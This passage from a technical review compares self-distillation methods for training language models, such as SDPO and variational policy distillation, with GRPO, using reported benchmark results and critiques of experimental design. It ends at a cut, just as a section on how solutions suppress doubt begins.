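In Song and colleagues' experiments, a much larger model wrote the critiques, so part of the benefit may have come from that model's knowledge. Hübotter and colleagues' method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), uses no larger model. The feedback on code comes from a program that runs it, and the teacher, called the *self-teacher*, is the model itself with that feedback in its prompt. *Self-distillation* trains a model to give the same probabilities without help in its prompt as it gives with that help.

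One of Song and colleagues' methods has almost the same name as SDPO, but it trains on a revised answer, whereas SDPO never prompts the model to revise.

### Scoring one attempt twice

SDPO repeats four steps.

1. The model attempts the problem with only the problem in its prompt.
2. A program runs the attempt and returns feedback, such as an error message and the input that caused it.
3. The software adds the feedback to the prompt and places the same attempt after it. The model then computes the probabilities of the attempt's tokens again.
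4. Training moves the probabilities without feedback toward the probabilities with it.

The third step takes little time, because a model can score existing text much faster than it can write new text. The new prompt contains the problem, a successful solution from another attempt in the same group, and an instruction to solve the problem correctly. If no other attempt succeeded, the prompt contains the error output instead of a solution.

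The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

loss = sum over positions of KL(p without feedback ‖ p with feedback)

KL(p ‖ q) = sum over possible tokens of [p(token) × log(p(token) / q(token))]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Training treats the probabilities with feedback as fixed targets, because otherwise the model could also reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

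The same loss can be written in terms of an advantage for each token:

advantage(token) = log [p(token | prompt, feedback, earlier text) / p(token | prompt, earlier text)]

At each position, the loss is minus the average advantage, weighted by the probabilities without feedback. Its gradient has two parts, one from the change in those probabilities and one from the change in the advantages. The second part is zero, because it adds up the changes in all the probabilities, which must always sum to 1. Training therefore moves the weights in the direction

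sum over positions and possible tokens of [p(token) × advantage(token) × ∇ log p(token)]

GRPO's update has the same form as SDPO's, but it uses a single advantage for the whole attempt and applies it only to the tokens the model wrote. Developers can therefore add SDPO to existing GRPO software by replacing GRPO's advantages with SDPO's. To save memory, Hübotter and colleagues compute SDPO's advantages for only the 20 or 100 most likely tokens at each position and treat the rest as one group.

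### The numbers example, token by token

The table uses made-up probabilities to show how "Don't include n" would affect `range(1, n + 1)`.

| Text so far | Next token | Without feedback | With feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the line | `return` | 98% | 98% | 0 |
| `range(1, n` | `+` | 90% | 5% | −2.89 |
| `range(1, n` | `))` | 8% | 93% | +2.45 |
| `range(1, n +` | `1` | 99% | 97% | −0.02 |

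The plus sign gets almost all the blame. The `1` after it gets hardly any, because `1` is the obvious next token after `n +`, regardless of the comment.

SDPO also makes `))` more likely, even though the attempt didn't contain it. Text2Grad's scores can't do this. When Hübotter and colleagues ran the example on Qwen3-8B, the advantages were close to zero except around the mistake.

In Luo and colleagues' method, having the same comment in the prompt raises the probability of code that includes n. SDPO lowers that probability by presenting the comment as feedback on an earlier attempt and asking for a correct solution. This works only if the model can already use feedback.

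Using one set of weights for both teacher and student can also make training unstable, because each update to the student changes the teacher. When the teacher always used the latest weights, accuracy on programming problems peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Accuracy was 48.8% with a teacher fixed at its initial weights, and 49.3% and 50.6% with two teachers whose weights changed slowly.

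### Results in programming

SDPO matched GRPO after a quarter as many attempts on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming contest problems from early 2025. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training. After training, SDPO's lead over GRPO came mostly from medium and hard problems.

Three later papers repeated the comparison with the same model. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) and *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (Li, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2026) each used SDPO as a baseline for a new method. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) trained each model from four random starting points.

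| Source | GRPO | SDPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hübotter and colleagues | 41.2% | 48.8% | 7.6 |
| *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* | 41.1% | 46.7% | 5.6 |
| *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* | 43.8% | 48.6% | 4.8 |
| Li and colleagues | 45.6% | 47.3% | 1.7 |

SDPO beat GRPO each time, but by very different margins. SDPO's scores vary by about two points across the papers and GRPO's by more than four, so the margins differ mainly because of GRPO's scores. Perhaps some teams tuned GRPO more carefully. The DAgger paper also reports a second measure, labelled accuracy, on which the two methods scored almost the same, at 64.3% and 63.9%.

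### Practising on the test problems

Hübotter and colleagues use the same 131 problems for training and validation. During training, the model gets feedback from a random half of each problem's test cases, while the validation score uses all of them. A program that only memorised the expected outputs from training would fail the other half, so the score measures whether the model can write working solutions, but only to problems it has practised repeatedly.

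The validation score therefore measures retention rather than transfer, and the improvement might not extend to new problems. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) lists the small, repeated problem set among the conditions under which SDPO had beaten GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues also note that their model's 48.8% is higher than Claude Sonnet 4's 40.5% on the public leaderboard, but this comparison is uninformative because their model had practised on the leaderboard's problems.

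GRPO used the same training problems, so the comparison is still fair. It shows that SDPO improves a model more than GRPO does when training repeats a fixed set of problems. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* also reports figures for training problems, which confirm this result but don't show whether it holds for new ones.

### A correct attempt as feedback

The team's other main experiment did test two models on questions held back from training, covering four sciences and tool use. Here the program returned only right or wrong, so the teacher's prompt contained a correct attempt by the same model at the same question. SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%.

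The comparison is well matched because both methods learn from the same attempts and the same verdicts. The difference must come from how SDPO uses them, most likely from its separate advantage for each token. Much of the gap comes from chemistry with the model Olmo3-7B, where SDPO scored 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. GRPO was ahead in biology with both models, and in tool use with Olmo3. With the best settings chosen separately for each task and model, GRPO's score in chemistry with Olmo3 rose to 67.7%, and the overall averages work out at 71.1% for SDPO and 68.4% for GRPO.

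SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long as GRPO's. On one chemistry question, the GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times, and got the answer wrong, while the SDPO model answered correctly in 764 tokens. Shorter answers take less computing time, but on other tasks they can come with weaker reasoning.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, gave the teacher a worked solution from a data set instead of a critique. A human pupil would have to compare the solution with her own work, but here the model makes the comparison when it scores its attempt with the solution in its prompt. Across four mathematics competitions, Qwen3-8B averaged 52.2% with this method and 51.3% with GRPO, while the smallest model did equally well with either. The method mainly saved computation, since it needed one short attempt per problem where GRPO used eight long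 ones.

Neither of Hübotter and colleagues' two experiments tests whether written feedback helps with new problems. The programming experiment had written feedback but reused its problems, while the science experiment had new questions but no written feedback. Li and colleagues come closer. They showed the model the letter of the correct option and had it write two or three sentences about each of its failed attempts at science questions. These critiques drew on the same information as GRPO's verdicts, plus whatever the model could work out from the correct answer. With them, plain SDPO had at most a small advantage over GRPO. It averaged 74.9% to GRPO's 73.1% on Qwen3-8B, but 67.5% to GRPO's 69.8% on the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

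### Richer information or finer credit?

SDPO uses more information about each attempt than GRPO does, and it gives each token its own advantage. To separate the effects of these two differences, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over all the tokens of an attempt and applied the average to every token, as GRPO does with its reward. If the attempt in the numbers example had 20 tokens, each would get an advantage of about −0.15.

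This version still clearly beat GRPO on the programming problems. It did worse than a version with one advantage per position, which did worse than full SDPO. In the talk *Rethinking Post-Training with Self-Distillation*, Hübotter (2026) summarised the result as "Rich feedback helps, even without credit assignment".

That seems right, but it also means that a single number per attempt can provide some of the benefit of written feedback, as long as the feedback is used to calculate it. Part of the improvement may come just from the number varying between attempts. When all eight attempts at a problem fail, GRPO's advantages are all zero, while the averaged SDPO advantages generally aren't, because the feedback changes the probability of each attempt by a different amount. A reward that gave partial credit, such as the share of test cases passed, would also distinguish between failed attempts,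 but the experiment didn't include one.

The team also compared SDPO with imitating the self-teacher. They had the initial self-teacher write answers, kept the correct ones and trained the model to produce them without the feedback, much as in the earlier methods that train on revisions. This reached 42.7%, hardly better than GRPO, and needed twice as many generated answers as SDPO for the same number of steps. A likely reason is that SDPO corrects the mistakes the model makes, whereas imitation trains it on correct answers that it may never come close to writing.

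### How much do error messages help?

In another test, the team varied the contents of the teacher's prompt. The second column gives the teacher's accuracy before training, and the third shows how often its new answer produced the same output as the failed attempt. The last column gives the model's accuracy after training, with no help in its prompt.

| Help in the teacher's prompt | Teacher's accuracy | Same output again | Trained model's accuracy |
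|---|---|---|---|
| Error output | 32.5% | 13.7% | 39.9% |
| The model's own correct solution | 42.4% | 12.1% | 42.6% |
| Error output and own solution | 42.5% | 10.1% | 48.3% |
| Both, and the original attempt | 39.3% | 30.0% | 44.5% |

With error messages alone, the models reached 39.9%, slightly below the 41.2% for GRPO, which uses a scalar reward, although GRPO trained for 80 steps and these models for 60. This weakens the argument that written feedback beats scores, because the error output is the only written feedback in the experiment.

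However, error messages are a limited kind of critique. A typical one reports a division by zero on line 73 and gives the input that caused it. This is correct, specific to the attempt and shows where the program failed, but it doesn't explain the mistake or propose a fix. The faulty reasoning may also be many lines before the crash. Reading the error output raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy only from 27.9% to 32.5%, so the teacher had little to pass on.

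Adding error messages to solutions made almost no difference to the teacher before training, but it improved the trained model by nearly six points. This may be because the standard prompt includes error output only when no attempt in the group succeeded, so solutions and error messages cover different problems. Error messages would then help mainly on problems the model hasn't yet solved, which also give GRPO no learning signal.

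Putting the original attempt in the teacher's prompt made the teacher repeat the earlier failure three times as often and made the trained model's answers less varied. Without the attempt in its prompt, the teacher still receives it one token at a time while scoring it, so it differs from a human tutor commenting on work without looking at it, which tutors would hardly do.

*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found no benefit from error messages in a different programming task. It used SDPO with a 120-billion-weight model on KernelBench, a test of writing efficient code for graphics chips. The model averaged 26.3% with feedback from running the code and 30.4% with only the original prompt, and it did better without feedback in all three runs. The paper suggests that a model this large may already know what the error messages would tell it. Three runs is a small sample, but the result is further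 evidence that more feedback does not always help.

### Model size and mixing in the reward

SDPO depends on a model's ability to use feedback in its prompt, and larger models are generally better at this. Hübotter and colleagues found that with Qwen3 models, SDPO was only slightly better than GRPO at the smallest sizes but much better at 8 billion parameters. With the older Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO.

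The advantage may not keep growing as models get larger. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, SDPO led by 4.8 points on Qwen3-8B and by 3.8 on Qwen3-14B (49.2% to 45.4%). It led by 13 points on Olmo-3-7B, so model family seems to matter at least as much as size over this range.

If the self-teacher is unreliable, the reward can act as a check on it. Hübotter and colleagues tried a weighted average of the two advantages:

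combined advantage = 0.9 × GRPO advantage + 0.1 × SDPO advantage

Combining the two signals clearly improved on SDPO with the 0.6-billion-weight model but did slightly worse than SDPO with larger ones. Li and colleagues tried three ways of mixing the signals on Qwen3-8B, which scored between 44.9% and 47.5% on the programming problems, compared with 47.3% for SDPO alone. A pass/fail reward at least measures actual success, whereas the self-teacher's probabilities may be wrong, but simply adding the two together doesn't seem to combine their strengths.

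### Problems the model has never solved

The case for written feedback is clearest when every attempt fails. GRPO can't help then, since its updates are zero until an attempt succeeds. Hübotter and colleagues picked 19 LiveCodeBench problems on which Qwen3-8B had less than a 50% chance of finding a solution in 64 attempts. The chance was below 3% on nine of them. They then trained the model on one problem at a time, using the error output from each batch of 16 attempts, and counted how many attempts it needed to find a first solution.

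On the nine hardest problems, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for sampling repeatedly from the untrained model and 35.6% for keeping feedback from earlier attempts in the prompt without changing the weights. A prompt has limited space, so this last method eventually had to drop the oldest feedback, while SDPO could store the effects of feedback in the weights.

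Before training, the self-teacher failed every attempt at 15 of the 19 problems. It could still improve the model, presumably because a teacher may lower the probability of a particular mistake even when it can't solve the problem. After enough such corrections, a correct attempt becomes more likely.

The team reports that SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as the alternatives to solve 22% of the hardest problems. Averaged over whole runs, the saving was smaller. SDPO took a mean of 1,739 attempts and repeated sampling took 2,180, with unsuccessful runs counted as 2,750. Results varied widely between problems. SDPO was slower than repeated sampling on eight of the 19 problems and 13 times as fast on two others.

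### Training the teacher too

SDPO never trains the self-teacher to interpret feedback. The teacher changes only because it shares weights with the model. Li and colleagues argue that it therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, and they propose *variational policy distillation* (VPD), which trains both. They give the teacher's view of an attempt a score:

score = β × log [p(attempt | prompt, feedback) / p(attempt | prompt)]

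This score is the sum of SDPO's advantages for the tokens in the attempt, multiplied by a constant β. In the first stage, VPD changes the weights so that the score rises for attempts that succeeded and falls for attempts that failed. The second stage is an SDPO update with the improved teacher as the target. The scalar reward therefore teaches the model to use the feedback that teaches it to solve problems.

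The gap between the teacher's scores for correct and incorrect attempts shrank quickly during SDPO training but kept growing under VPD. The accuracy figures below are for programming, where the feedback was error output, and science questions, where it was either a correct attempt or the model's own critiques.

| Task and model | GRPO | SDPO | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, Qwen3-8B | 45.6% | 47.3% | 49.6% |
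| Science with correct attempts, Qwen3-8B | 73.1% | 74.4% | 77.2% |
| Science with critiques, Qwen3-8B | 73.1% | 74.9% | 78.1% |
| Science with correct attempts, Qwen3-1.7B | 69.8% | 66.3% | 74.3% |
| Science with critiques, Qwen3-1.7B | 69.8% | 67.5% | 72.0% |

Training the teacher raised the 1.7-billion-weight model's results from below GRPO's to above them. This supports the idea that small models struggle with SDPO because they can't use the feedback well. Critiques also worked about as well as correct attempts, although the smaller model learned more from correct attempts under VPD.

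VPD's improvement is sensitive to how often the teacher is updated. Li and colleagues update it once for every five updates of the model. Updating it after every model update lowered the 1.7-billion-weight model's average from 74.3% to 70.2%, and updating it after every ten lowered the average to 69.3%. Those scores are about the same as GRPO's 69.8%, so VPD clearly beat GRPO on this model at only one of the three frequencies they tried. VPD also takes 30% to 55% longer to run than SDPO.

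Li and colleagues found two situations in which GRPO remained the best method. The first was training on difficult mathematics, where SDPO's performance collapsed and VPD only delayed the decline. Zhao and colleagues' small gains in mathematics suggest that this collapse isn't inevitable, but they used worked solutions and kept the teacher's weights fixed. The second was training a model that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions. A model that can't follow a comment in its prompt can't use that comment to teach itself. On science questions, SDPO's accuracy fell to zero within a few steps, while VPD reached 64.0% and GRPO 74.5%.

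### Hints in the training of Composer 2.5

By May 2026 at least one company had used a similar method in a commercial product. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, describes its approach in *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the announcement of a model that writes and edits code over long sessions. TechTalks' *How Cursor’s Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) identifies the technique as on-policy self-distillation, the family of methods that includes SDPO. "On-policy" means the model trains on its own attempts.

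An attempt by such a model can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens and hundreds of tool calls, such as file searches. Suppose the model calls a tool that doesn't exist and gets a "Tool not found" error, but still completes the task. The mistake barely affects the final reward, so training on the reward alone would do little to discourage it.

For a mistake like this, Cursor inserts a short hint just before the faulty turn, such as a reminder of the available tools. The hint makes the model less likely to call the unavailable tool and more likely to call a valid replacement. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint toward its probabilities with the hint, for that turn only. Cursor used this method for various kinds of behaviour, including coding style and how the model communicates with users.

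SDPO rescores the whole attempt and relies on the self-teacher to find the mistake. Cursor's method starts with the mistake already located, so the teacher only has to correct it. This should be easier, but someone or something has to find the faulty turn and write a suitable hint. The announcement doesn't explain how Cursor does this at scale.

Cursor used the hints alongside the ordinary scalar reward for the whole attempt. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that this reward covered brevity and elegance as well as success. The reward could therefore favour attempts that worked, while the hints corrected particular turns within them.

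Cursor says that Composer 2.5 is substantially better than Composer 2, but it hasn't published a comparison of training with and without hints. It also made the training tasks harder and used 25 times as many synthetic ones, so the hints might account for much of the improvement or very little. Cursor's decision to use hints in an expensive training run suggests that its engineers found them useful, but outsiders can't tell how useful they were, or whether a well-designed penalty for calling missing tools would have worked as well.

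Public evidence of other commercial use is limited. In his April 2026 talk, Hübotter said that TRL, a widely used library for training language models, had added self-distillation. He also said that the developers of Qwen and GLM-5 use on-policy distillation, but in that method the teacher is a stronger model and needs no critique. *A Brief Overview* (Cui, Li and Li, 2026) describes many more variants of self-distillation. Several use the reward to determine whether an attempt should become more or less likely, and the self-teacher to determine how much each token should change.

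## Which properties of a critique matter to a model

Song and colleagues' critiques, SDPO's error messages and Cursor's hints differ in who wrote them, what the writer knew and whether they located the mistake. The training methods differ too, so we can't tell which kind of feedback is best by comparing their results, only by running an experiment in which nothing but the feedback changes.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

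Both methods should train on each problem the same number of times and use about the same amount of compute. Compute is harder to match because GRPO needs a group of attempts at each problem, while self-distillation can learn from one attempt but may also need a critic to read it and write a critique. If the critic is a large model that writes at length, one critique may take more compute than several extra attempts by a small model.

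The critic's knowledge is easy to overlook. If the critic has seen the answer, or could work it out when the model in training couldn't, its critique may help only because it reveals part of the solution. For a fair comparison, the other method needs the same knowledge in a different form, for example through training on the worked solution.

Several earlier experiments controlled for part of this. Chen and colleagues shuffled feedback among problems, Song and colleagues cut critiques down to a verdict, and Luo and colleagues took comments and scores from the same model.

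Another control keeps the repeated tries but replaces the feedback with dummy feedback that has no content. *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence* (2026) used this control, without any training, in an auditing task for Verus, a tool that checks proofs about programs. A model had three tries to find evidence that a checker would certify. It succeeded in 59.0% of 144 cases when the tries were independent, 49.3% with dummy feedback between tries, and 27.1% with real feedback. The content of the feedback therefore accounts for about 22 of the 32 percentage points lost, and revising an earlier try rather than starting over accounts for the other 10. A single try succeeded in 26.4% of cases, so the model gained almost nothing from two more tries with real feedback.

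### A critique that follows the model's own steps

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared three ways of training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics. The first was GRPO with a reward for correct answers. The other two were self-distillation with a teacher fixed at its initial weights, and they differed only in whether the teacher's prompt contained a reference solution or a critique. QwQ-32B, a larger model, wrote each critique using both the reference solution and the student's attempt.

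The critic had to copy the correct steps of the attempt almost word for word. At the first mistake, it had to write the corrected step in the same notation, without quoting the faulty one, and then continue to the final answer. If the whole attempt was correct, it had to copy all of it.

Suppose the model is adding 1/2 and 1/3. It correctly notes that the common denominator is 6, but writes 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/12. The critique would repeat the step about the denominator, replace the next one with 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6 and give 5/6 as the answer. A reference solution might compute (3 + 2)/(2 × 3) = 5/6 directly, which is equally correct but shares little wording with the attempt.

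Kara and Ersoy selected 312 problems that the critic could solve but that Qwen3-1.7B got right in fewer than 5 of 16 attempts. They trained on 282 and tested on the other 30, with 12 answers per test problem. The table gives the average share of correct answers, the share of problems on which the most common answer was correct, and the share with at least one correct answer.

| Training | Average accuracy | Majority answer correct | At least one correct |
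|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.72% | 26.67% | 76.67% |
| Self-distillation, reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% | 86.67% |
| Self-distillation, step-by-step critique | 35.83% | 56.67% | 90.00% |

The critique's 16-point lead over GRPO is weak evidence about the value of critique itself, because GRPO's reward conveyed only whether an answer was right, while the critique contained a complete solution from a model about 19 times as large. The problems were also hard, which put GRPO at a disadvantage because it learns nothing from groups of attempts that all fail.

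GRPO may also have had less training. Kara and Ersoy write that every method went through the problems seven times, but that GRPO covered an eighth as many problems per update. They compare all three methods between updates 10 and 70. By update 70, self-distillation would have finished its seven passes and GRPO only about one.

The comparison with the reference solution is much fairer, because both prompts contain a correct derivation and the answer. The main difference is whether the derivation follows the model's own attempt, although QwQ-32B's diagnosis of the error may also have helped.

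However, the lead in that comparison was 5.27 points, or 129 correct answers against 110 out of 360. By majority answer, the critique-trained model solved 17 of the 30 problems and the other self-distilled model solved 13. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Kara and Ersoy also saved a copy of each model every 10 updates and, for each measure, reported the copy that scored best on the same 30 problems. This raises every method's reported scores, especially when they fluctuate during training. At the end of training, self-distillation led GRPO by only about 8 points.

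### Why repeating a step works better than approving it

Kara and Ersoy compared the two kinds of help by plotting the advantage of each token in individual attempts. The advantage is positive where the help makes the token more likely.

For a fully correct attempt, the critique produced positive advantages throughout. The reference solution produced negative advantages almost everywhere, because it shifted the teacher toward the reference's wording and approach. Training on those negative advantages would have pushed the model away from a correct solution.

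When an attempt contained a mistake, the critique produced advantages that were positive before the faulty step and dropped sharply around it. With the reference solution, the drop was spread over the whole attempt, so the model got much less information about where it had gone wrong. The critique and the reference solution produced similar patterns only for an attempt in which the model had guessed at values until it ran out of space. The critic found little to preserve in that attempt and wrote a full solution of its own.

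Localised changes don't always require copying. Gensyn's *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, a blog post about the same work, gives the example of a program containing `i % 3 = 0`, where Python requires `==`. The feedback identifies the line and suggests `==`, and probabilities change most around that error. Code can be phrased in fewer ways than a written derivation, which may be why a short comment is enough here.

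In the mathematics problems, Kara and Ersoy found that the tokens of correct steps got negative advantages when the critic wrote "This step is correct" instead of repeating the step. The teacher's prompt then didn't contain the step, and there are many ways to phrase a correct step. In the fractions example, the teacher might assign a higher probability to "Convert both to sixths" than to the model's "The common denominator is 6". Training would then make the model's wording less likely, even though it was correct.

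Copying the whole attempt fails in the opposite way. When the critic quoted the faulty step and then corrected it, the advantages were overwhelmingly positive, even for the mistake. Kara and Ersoy suspect that the cause is *induction heads*, components of a language model that continue a repeated passage as it continued the first time. If the prompt contains "A B" and the model reaches A again, they raise the probability of B, even if B is labeled a mistake in the next sentence of the prompt. This would also explain why SDPO's teacher repeated more failures when its prompt included the original attempt.

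The explanation is a hypothesis, since Kara and Ersoy didn't examine the model's internals. They illustrate the two rejected formats with plots of single attempts and report no accuracy for models trained on either format. Still, the plots suggest that a critique for self-distillation needs to preserve the wording of whatever the model got right. None of the five properties of comments to people covers this.

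### Measuring actionability before training

Because actionability depends on the learner, nobody can read it off a comment alone. With a model, though, researchers can measure something close to it before any training:

gap = accuracy with the feedback in the prompt − accuracy without it

He, Sieber and Saponati (2026), in *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, tested whether this gap predicts how much a model gains from self-distillation. The team, from Tufa Labs in Zürich, trained Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench programming problems with six versions of the teacher's prompt. One version added nothing to the problem, and another added general advice on programming. The rest contained error output, material from correct solutions, or both. Each version ran three times, and the average results lay close to a straight line:

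gain in accuracy = 1.49 × gap − 0.003

If putting feedback in the prompt raises accuracy by 10 percentage points, the line predicts that training will raise accuracy without the feedback by about 14.6 points. The line accounts for about 95% of the variation between the six averages. He and colleagues found nearly the same slope, 1.51, when they kept the type of feedback fixed and compared Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights.

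A model can gain more than its teacher's initial lead, partly because the teacher's weights slowly follow the model's, so the teacher improves during training. The two quantities also aren't quite comparable, because the initial gap was measured with more random sampling than the final gain.

For Olmo-3-7B, the slope was only 0.66, so the same 10-point gap predicts a gain of about 7 points. A developer could use the gap to choose between kinds of feedback for one model, but would need some training runs with that model to predict the size of the gain.

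The evidence for the law is weaker than its close fit suggests. Judging by its reported p-value, the Olmo line appears to be fitted to only three types of feedback. He and colleagues also left out their runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, which were inconclusive and may have needed different settings. They checked the law by predicting each type of feedback from the others, but they report the same R² for this check as for the ordinary fit, when it would normally be lower.

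SDPO's experiment with different teacher prompts allows a rough outside check of the line. Adding error output to the solutions in the prompt barely changed the teacher's initial accuracy, so the line predicts a gain of about 21 points with or without it. The actual gains were about 20 points with error output and 15 without. An average gap doesn't show which problems the feedback helps with.

The measure also fails when feedback contains the answer. In Kara and Ersoy's experiment, the teacher could presumably have copied the right answer from either the reference solution or the critique, so the gap would have been large for both and would not have shown that the critique produced a more precise signal. The gap is a better measure of actionability when the model still has to work something out.

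### Models that fail to use good feedback

A gap can be small because the feedback is poor or because the model can't use it. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out poor feedback. They tested three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on nine tasks, without training the models. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback with access to the correct answer and, where available, a full solution. Software masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. The model could then try again, up to ten times.

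Detailed feedback helped far more than stating only that the answer was wrong. On the AIME24 mathematics problems, it raised the final accuracy of the Llama models by 27 to 33 points. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it added 7 to 13 points.

Even so, every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the sound feedback it received. The best models fell short by 15% to 25% on AIME and 3% to 8% on GPQA. Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the problems from four of the tasks that the Claude models never solved. It attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to "feedback resistance", meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but the Claude model didn't incorporate it.

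That label covers both a model that ignores a comment and one that tries to follow it and fails. Inability seems likely in one task, multiplication under unfamiliar rules, where no model got above 20% even after ten tries. But on multiple-choice questions, models often returned to options the feedback had already ruled out. A GPQA question has four options, so a model that never repeated a wrong one would be right by the fourth try. Llama 4 Maverick reached only about 86% after ten rounds of being told its answer was wrong.

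Jiang and colleagues also had two of the Llama models generate 25 answers at a time and discard those they had already tried. This helped, but didn't close the gap. Resistance wasn't clearly related to how confident a model was, how familiar the topic was or how many reasoning steps a problem needed. Different models got stuck on different questions.

Newer models appear to use feedback better, at least in a simpler test. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took answers to hard questions, mostly about code and mathematics, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each. For example, it might remove the condition from a database command so that it deleted all users instead of only inactive ones. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B then tried to improve the answers. The table shows how often they fixed the planted error.

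| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer contains a problem | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

This comparison comes closest to testing the properties separately, because the errors are of the same kind in every row and even the models without feedback got a second try. Telling Qwen3-8B that something was wrong raised its success rate by 10 points. Naming the problem added 6 more, and proposing a fix added another 15. A proposed fix therefore seems to help a weaker model most when it is revising an answer, though it also comes closest to revealing the answer.

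Gemini 3 Flash still missed 4.4% of the errors when the feedback explained how to fix them. This is much less friction than Jiang and colleagues found, but the tasks are not comparable. Following an instruction to restore a missing condition is easier than using a hint to solve a competition problem, and Gemini had planted the errors itself. With feedback from real users, Gemini resolved 89% of the issues, compared with 70% without feedback. Qwen3-8B resolved 53% with feedback and 26% without. These figures are less reliable, because a model judged whether each issue was resolved, and its judgments agreed only weakly with human annotators'.

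The full feedback raised Qwen3-8B's score by 32 points but Gemini 3 Flash's by only 9, since Gemini could already fix most of the errors alone. In He and colleagues' experiments, the gap grew with model size because the smallest models couldn't use the feedback. Perhaps the gap is largest for models in between, which can follow a critique but couldn't have produced it themselves. If so, critics will have to find subtler errors as models improve, or models will gain less from self-distillation.

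### Run-time feedback that added nothing

On KernelBench, SDPO did worse with feedback from running the code (26.3%) than without it (30.4%). One explanation is that the model was strong and had little to learn from the feedback. The details in *Surprisal-Guided Selection* suggest other explanations.

The feedback reported whether the program compiled, whether its output was correct, how fast it ran and any error messages. For a program that already worked, this amounted to a speed measurement with no indication of how to make it faster. As in standard SDPO, the teacher's prompt also left out the program, which may have made the measurements harder to interpret.

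The comparison used only five programming tasks, and results varied widely between runs, from 18.8% to 35.6% with feedback and from 23.8% to 38.8% without it. But the gap within each run was 3 to 5 points, so it may be real.

Neither version improved the model, however. Before this training, 39.8% of its programs for the same tasks were both correct and faster than the reference. A teacher that sees only the original prompt has no information to pass on, and the corresponding gain in He and colleagues' experiments was close to zero. The result therefore suggests that a few updates of this kind of training hurt performance on these tasks. It is weaker evidence that execution feedback is useless for writing fast code.

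### Summaries and full records

In some systems, the learner is an agent that rewrites a program, and no weights change. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code improve a language model's *harness*, the code that selects what to store and what to put in the model's prompt. The model, GPT-OSS-120B, stayed fixed and classified texts such as descriptions of legal cases. The team varied how much information the agent received about what happened when each harness was tested.

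In every condition, the agent saw the code and scores of earlier harnesses. In one condition it also got summaries written by a language model, and in another it could search the full traces, which recorded each test's prompts, outputs and other events. The table shows the accuracy of the harnesses the agent wrote and how many beat a plain prompt without examples.

| Information for the agent | Median accuracy | Best accuracy | Harnesses that beat the plain prompt |
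|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 34.6% | 41.3% | 26 |
| Scores and summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% | 23 |
| Scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% | 39 |

Of the three, the summaries most resemble a written critique, but they made almost no difference to the median, and the best harness was slightly worse. Lee and colleagues think summarising removed details the agent needed for its diagnosis. A trace records what happened at each step without explaining errors or proposing fixes, but a capable agent can work out the explanation itself. In another experiment, two early revisions to a harness both lowered its score. The agent noticed that both included the same edit to the prompt, suspected that edit was the cause, and tested the other changes without it.

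The *MoMHa* paper (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026), which describes a later system of the same kind, reports a larger drop from adding summaries. It gives best accuracies of 41.0% with scores alone, 34.9% with scores and summaries, and 57.0% with full traces. The 41.0% and 57.0% match Lee and colleagues' best accuracies rounded to whole numbers, but the 34.9% is identical to their median for summaries. If the figures come from the same experiment, best accuracy fell by only 2.6 points, from 41.3% to 38.7%.

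The advantage of traces may also be limited to certain tasks. In a broader test, Mukherjee and Tanjim gave their agent either full traces or only a scalar reward, then ran the resulting harnesses on twelve models. Across seven kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and text classification, average accuracy was 53.9% with either signal. Traces helped only on the safety tests, where the harness had to get models to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. The safety score was 78.1% with traces and 75.4% with the scalar reward.

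## When richer feedback makes a model worse

Li and colleagues saw SDPO's performance collapse when they trained a model on difficult mathematics. In March 2026, Jeonghye Kim and colleagues proposed a cause for such failures in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* They proposed that a model stops expressing doubt when its prompt contains a solution, and that self-distillation then trains the model to write with the same confidence when it has no solution.

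### How solutions suppress doubt

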